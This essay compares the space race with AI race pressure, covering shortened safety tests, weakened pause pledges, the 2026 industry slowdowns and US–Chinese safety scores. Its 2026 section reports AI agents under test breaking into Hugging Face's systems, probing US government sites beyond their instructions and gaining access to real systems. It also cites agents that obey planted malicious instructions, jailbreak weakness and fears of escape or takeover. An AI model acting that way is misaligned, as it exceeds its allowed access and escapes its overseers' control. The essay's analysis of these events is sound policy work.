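The White House's Action Plan offers the space race as a model for winning in AI. In that race, crew members on both sides died within three months of each other. On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the launch of Apollo 1 in a sealed capsule at Cape Kennedy, Florida, when a fire broke out. The capsule was full of pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely. Its hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to undo, and the rising pressure held it shut. All three men died before anyone could reach them.

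NASA's review board reported in April that it could not be certain what had ignited the fire, but thought an electrical fault was most likely. It also blamed the oxygen, the amount of flammable material in the cabin, vulnerable wiring and plumbing, and poor arrangements for escape and rescue. Nobody had classified the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it. The board concluded that the Apollo team, absorbed in the difficult problems of space travel, had neglected "mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety".

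It is harder to say whether the race was to blame. NASA was working to President Kennedy's deadline of a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s, and it had accepted delivery of the capsule with 113 significant engineering changes still to make. Gene Kranz, a flight director, later recalled telling his staff that they had been too "gung ho" about the schedule. But the Senate committee that investigated blamed overconfidence for the failure to see the danger. NASA had used pure oxygen in both of its earlier crewed programmes without a fire in flight, and those years of success could have made it complacent even without a race.

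The Soviet case looks more like corner-cutting. Before Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, Soviet engineers had flown two successful uncrewed tests in a row. Their new Soyuz spacecraft had three uncrewed tests in late 1966 and early 1967, and all three went seriously wrong. By then no Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, while American astronauts had flown ten Gemini missions, and 1967 was the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. On 23 April the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 with Vladimir Komarov on board. One of its two solar panels failed to open, which left the craft short of power, and controllers ordered Komarov home early. The next day his main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve parachute tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

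The Soviet commission blamed the design of the parachute container, which had gripped the parachute too tightly for the smaller braking parachute to pull it out. Boris Chertok, one of the senior engineers, later suggested that a shortcut in the factory had left the inside of the container rough and sticky. The commission gave a purely technical explanation, probably because its officials could hardly blame their own leaders for the launch date. The decision to fly a man in a spacecraft that had failed every test is stronger evidence of haste than anything in the American record.

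After the fire, NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months. Engineers built a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, replaced flammable materials, protected the wiring and, on the launch pad, filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. Congress set up a permanent safety panel to advise NASA. Apollo 7 carried the first crew in October 1968, and Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline.

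The United States therefore won the race despite a long pause for safety, but other circumstances helped. The Soviet programme had also stopped, and its next crewed flight, Soyuz 3, came 18 months after Komarov's death and about two weeks after Apollo 7. The Saturn V rocket and the lunar lander were not ready in early 1967, so part of the delay would have happened anyway. NASA also had a very large budget. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it received more than 4% of federal spending from 1964 to 1966, which let it work on speed and safety together. The model doesn't allow for this because it assumes a fixed trade-off between the two.

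NASA still took risks after the fire. In December 1968 it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first Saturn V to carry people, although two engines had shut down early on the rocket's previous flight. Engineers had traced the faults and tested the repairs on the ground. Managers switched the mission to a lunar flight mainly because the lunar lander was late, but they also had intelligence that the Soviet Union might soon send its own crew around the Moon.

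Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the *Challenger* disaster, which killed seven people, as an example of the dangers of racing into space. It is an odd choice, because the shuttle exploded in 1986, long after the Moon race was over. NASA had already learned from Apollo 1 what could happen, but the presidential commission that investigated *Challenger* found that an ambitious flight schedule had put the agency under pressure, even without a Soviet rival to beat.

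## How AI companies have behaved under race pressure

The US and Chinese governments both describe AI as a contest, but the US has dropped safety rules to go faster, while China has kept its rules and added more. If a government's push to race makes developers careless, we would expect American companies to cut more corners than Chinese ones. Outsiders can compare companies on whether they publish safety tests by the time they release a model, how long testers get, whether anyone outside the company checks the work, and whether the company leaves its written promises intact. American companies have weakened more promises than Chinese ones, but they had also made far more of them.

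### Shortened tests and late reports

One of the clearest reports of haste concerns OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. The report describes a launch date that nobody would move, which is evidence that such accusations usually lack. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

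In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3 model, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. People close to the company blamed pressure to keep up with rivals such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be partly true, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for.

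Late reports are easier to prove because the dates are public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the document describing its tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental, although anybody could use it. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. A late report prevents outsiders from objecting before the release, though it doesn't prove that the company skipped the tests.

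Outside checks on AI companies are also limited. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found that almost none of them gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff. That delay matters if the danger is that the model might escape, since it could do so during internal use. None of the nine had run a trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm.

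### Promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, which sets out the safeguards a model with dangerous abilities needs before release. A new clause lets OpenAI lower those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

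There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If a rival's unprotected model already helps anyone who asks to make a pathogen, OpenAI's own safeguards prevent much less harm. The argument works poorly for loss of control, because a second model that might escape adds to the danger. OpenAI also decides for itself when the clause applies. If every company adopted the same clause, the least careful of them could set the standard for all. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choice.

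Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. The new policy drops Anthropic's promise to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards. According to one of the institute's reviewers, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, and even that depends on what competitors are doing. The version in force from 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

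An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The company's statement cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). The employee who led the policy revision gave a different reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on an internet forum. This employee had pushed for the change for about a year and thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

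This looks like a strong case of corner-cutting, because Anthropic departed from a written baseline and gave competition as a reason. However, it gave up a promise about the future rather than cancelling a test, and it added regular risk reports, outside reviews of them and a public list of safety goals. By its own assessment, it has met at least one of these goals early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways past the filters that block questions about biological weapons. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such flaws, and the company said it had achieved this on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. But a research goal is much easier to keep than a promise to pause, because it does not require the company to delay a model.

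According to the institute, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause commitments. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board", though OpenAI's clause came ten months earlier. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments replaced it with anything durable.

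The reasons that companies gave for these changes rarely mention another country.

| Company and date | Change | Company's stated reason | Rival named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Less time for testers | More efficient, automated tests | None |
| Google, March 2025 | Model card about three weeks late | The release was experimental | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards may be lowered if a rival lowers its own | The risk may already have changed | Any frontier developer |
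| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pledge to pause dropped | Competition and weak regulation | Competitors in general |

These companies talk about China mostly when they discuss government policy or explain why they will not stop altogether. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House about Chinese competition while asking for relief from state AI laws. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Competition with China may therefore limit how far American companies will slow down, while commercial rivalry explains more of their day-to-day haste. But companies' stated reasons are weak evidence of their motives, and the "competitors" they mention could include DeepSeek as well as Google.

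### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its safeguards had been inadequate. In those months, the two leading American developers did something both had treated as nearly impossible for a company to do alone.

As late as June, Anthropic and OpenAI had supported a pause only if several well-funded companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. No company had offered to go first. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing down anyway. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack, the highest in the company's framework. *OpenAI Is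 Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

The August pause did not delay GPT-6 Astra for long. The model was on the market by 11 September, and demand was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription to save computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company short of chips loses less by pausing training, because it can use some of the same chips to serve customers. The pause may still have been sincere, but it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety than it seemed.

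OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. The pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT and the service that OpenAI sells to other software companies kept running, as the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) noted, so the company lost eleven days of progress but little or no revenue. The lasting changes may matter more than the pause itself. Frontier training no longer has live internet access, and OpenAI now requires a review before its own staff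 can start using a new model, which answers part of the institute's criticism.

In July, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for evaluation, gained access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: a tendency to rationalise and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in reports published with earlier models. This was more open than most developers have been, but it also means that Anthropic kept releasing models with known faults of this kind. After the incidents, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential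 training, according to 北京商报.

In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over computers across the internet. He proposed three steps:

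1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. On 30 November, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had then delayed the training by at least six weeks. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had caused the delay. This makes the delay better evidence of a change in priorities than OpenAI's pauses, which followed failures it could hardly ignore. The delay also came eleven days after Anthropic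 went public, raising $81 billion. New shareholders seldom welcome a delay, although a company that has just raised that much money can easily afford one.

Both chief executives described competition as a problem companies could do something about. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. Roytburg thought Altman's remarks to the UN Security Council about slowing down undercut the industry's usual argument that companies are trapped in a race. Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" and cited China mainly as a reason not to stop altogether. He also argued that the United States would keep its lead under a coordinated slowdown.

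The critic Dave Karpf accepts the diagnosis but distrusts the person who offered it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he blames an unrestrained race for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A leader benefits if its competitors agree to hold their positions, which is a good reason to want regulators to set the pace. But Anthropic's request also fits the race model, in which the team with the largest lead can be careful with the least risk of losing the race. Being ahead explains OpenAI's pauses less well, since by Karpf's own account OpenAI was behind Anthropic.

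Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, which pushes others to race too. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no real choice. The events of 2026 support this view fairly well. In February the company said it made little sense to bind itself alone. It still delayed a model unilaterally in November, but did not restore the promise it had dropped.

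President Trump was meanwhile refusing to slow anything. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. The companies most exposed to Washington's race posture were therefore becoming more careful while the posture stayed the same. The posture still limits what they can do together. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law treats agreements between rivals with suspicion, and a president who opposes brakes is less likely to provide that support. (The White House has not been uniformly hostile. Amodei also cites a White House accord on superintelligence that recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.)

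### How American and Chinese companies score

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index is the broadest comparison of developers in the two countries. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, before the slowdowns. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, each grading only the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades on the American university scale, where an F is worth 0, a C 2 and an A 4.

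| Company | Country | Score | Grade | Change since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | Same |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | Down from C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | 2.01 | C | Same |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | Up from D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | 0.88 | D- | Down from D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | Same |
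| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | Down from D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | Down from D |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | Not graded before |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, the opposite of what the simple race hypothesis predicts. But with so few companies, chance could produce much of this pattern. If country made no difference, randomly shuffling the eight ranks would put the Chinese companies this low or lower about one time in 14. The range among American companies, from 0.65 to 2.66, is also about twice as wide as the gap between the national averages, so knowing which company built a model is more informative than knowing which country it came from.

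The gap depends heavily on what the experts were grading. Converting the letter grades in each area into numbers gives these averages:

| Area | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |

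The Chinese companies do almost as well as the American ones on current harms, a category that includes tests of the models and the record of incidents, and Z.ai and Alibaba both score higher than Meta and xAI. The Chinese companies fall far behind in the areas that depend on what a company publishes about its plans, tests and organisation. All five American companies had published a safety framework, while none of the Chinese companies had. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. The current-harms score is also an imperfect measure of how careful a company is, because American products have more users in the countries where journalists and courts record the harm, and the experts counted lawsuits brought against OpenAI and Google over suicides.

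The institute has its own position in this debate. It published the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, and companies get credit in its index for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. They also get credit for answering the institute's own survey, which Z.ai did but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Other indicators measure participation in the G7's reporting scheme and the European Union's code of practice, which Chinese companies have less reason to join. To correct for this, the institute gave the experts a guide to Chinese regulation. The panel included Zeng Yi from Beijing and Stuart Russell, both veterans of the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists.

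The main written promises by Chinese developers date from December 2024, when 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open. Unlike the commitments that companies made in Seoul earlier that year, these did not include setting thresholds beyond which developers would stop. One of the institute's experts dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Counting broken commitments makes the more ambitious companies look worse, because a company that never promised to pause cannot go back on that promise. DeepSeek did not join the second round of Chinese commitments in 2025, which is the nearest Chinese equivalent to a retreat.

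Government tests avoid some of these problems because they examine the model instead of the paperwork. CAISI, the American testing centre, published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It found the weakness to jailbreaks that Anthropic cites in its case for chip controls. It also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their task. These gaps are too large to dismiss as bias. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in persuading customers not to use Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. DeepSeek's results are also weak evidence about Alibaba or Z.ai.

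CAISI's results can be checked against those of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that wants Chinese developers to take frontier risks more seriously. In November 2025 it launched a platform that runs the same tests on American, Chinese and European models, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The platform measures dangerous abilities as well as safeguards, because a weak model with poor safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong model with good ones. CAISI's jailbreak rates don't account for those abilities. But neither organisation measures whether a developer hurried, and a low score could come from haste, inexperience or a lack of interest in safety.

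### Why the comparison does not settle the cause

The results conflict because some measure the strength of companies' safety programmes and others measure changes to their promises. American companies have stronger programmes than Chinese companies, but most of the American companies have recently weakened their promises about when they would stop. Chinese companies had few such promises to weaken. The stronger American programmes count against the idea that a national race posture makes companies careless, while the weakened promises seem to support it.

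Changes over time should be more informative, because many differences between the countries stay fairly constant from year to year. The institute graded eight companies twice, and four companies' grades fell: OpenAI and xAI in the United States, and Z.ai and DeepSeek in China. That is two of five American companies and two of three Chinese ones, which gives no sign that the stronger race posture did more damage. But the winter grades came almost a year after President Trump had returned to office, too late to serve as a baseline from before the American turn. The experts may also have become stricter as the models became more dangerous.

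The GPT-4o launch is harder to explain by national posture. OpenAI hurried those tests in 2024, when President Biden's reporting rules were in force, and its deadline fell a day before an event held by Google, another American company. Commercial rivalry was enough to shorten the tests without any pressure from Washington.

The two countries also differ in ways that would affect these measures even if neither government mentioned a race:

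- *Capability.* A model has to be good at hacking before it can break out of a test environment, so the most advanced companies have the most incidents to report. They also have the most to test for. A developer that is several months behind may reason that its rivals have already released something just as dangerous.
- *Open release.* The leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. An outside tester can then examine a model without the filters that a company puts around its own service, which makes its safeguards look weaker. Openness also makes inspection easier, so it counts in the developer's favour on one measure and against it on another.
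- *Liability.* American developers face lawsuits from injured users and from states, which gives them a financial reason to test and to keep records. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want to keep that pressure, though neither thinks it is enough to make frontier AI safe. A Chinese developer has more to fear from the regulator that reviews its filing, and that review concentrates on political content.
- *Computing power.* Thorough tests use chips that a company could otherwise use for training or customers. American export controls have made chips scarcer in China, so they may have made testing there relatively more expensive.

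Published safety frameworks also reflect the law. The Future of Life Institute reports that American companies expanded theirs as deadlines under state and European rules approached. Some of their advantage over Chinese companies may come from regulations that supporters of a faster race want to remove. Mistral also complicates this explanation, because it finished last even though it is based in the European Union, which has the strictest AI rules in the index.

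A government's stance on the race could still affect safety indirectly. Anthropic gave two reasons for dropping its pledge, competition and the lack of effective regulation, and the US government is partly responsible for the second. When a government removes rules to help win a race, safety depends on each company restraining itself even though its rivals may not. The pressure would then come from commercial rivalry, and the race with China would explain why no rules limited it. The timing fits this account, since OpenAI added its clause about rivals within three months of Trump's return to office. But DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model the month he took office, so the clause could equally have been a response to a new competitor.

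Two main countries and fewer than ten companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically. Hill and Stein could measure the effect of racing on protein research because they had a comparison group of scientists with little reason to hurry. Frontier AI has no such group, since every leading developer has rivals. The best substitute would be to follow a company over time and see whether it shortens its tests when a competitor is about to launch a model. If it shortens them as much before an American rival's launch as before a Chinese one, commercial pressure is probably the main cause.

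That would require knowing the date when evaluators first received a near-final version of each model and the date when the company released it. Companies do not routinely publish the first date, although it would reveal almost nothing useful to competitors. Embedded evaluators, like those Anthropic has let in, could record it and any test that the company planned and then dropped.
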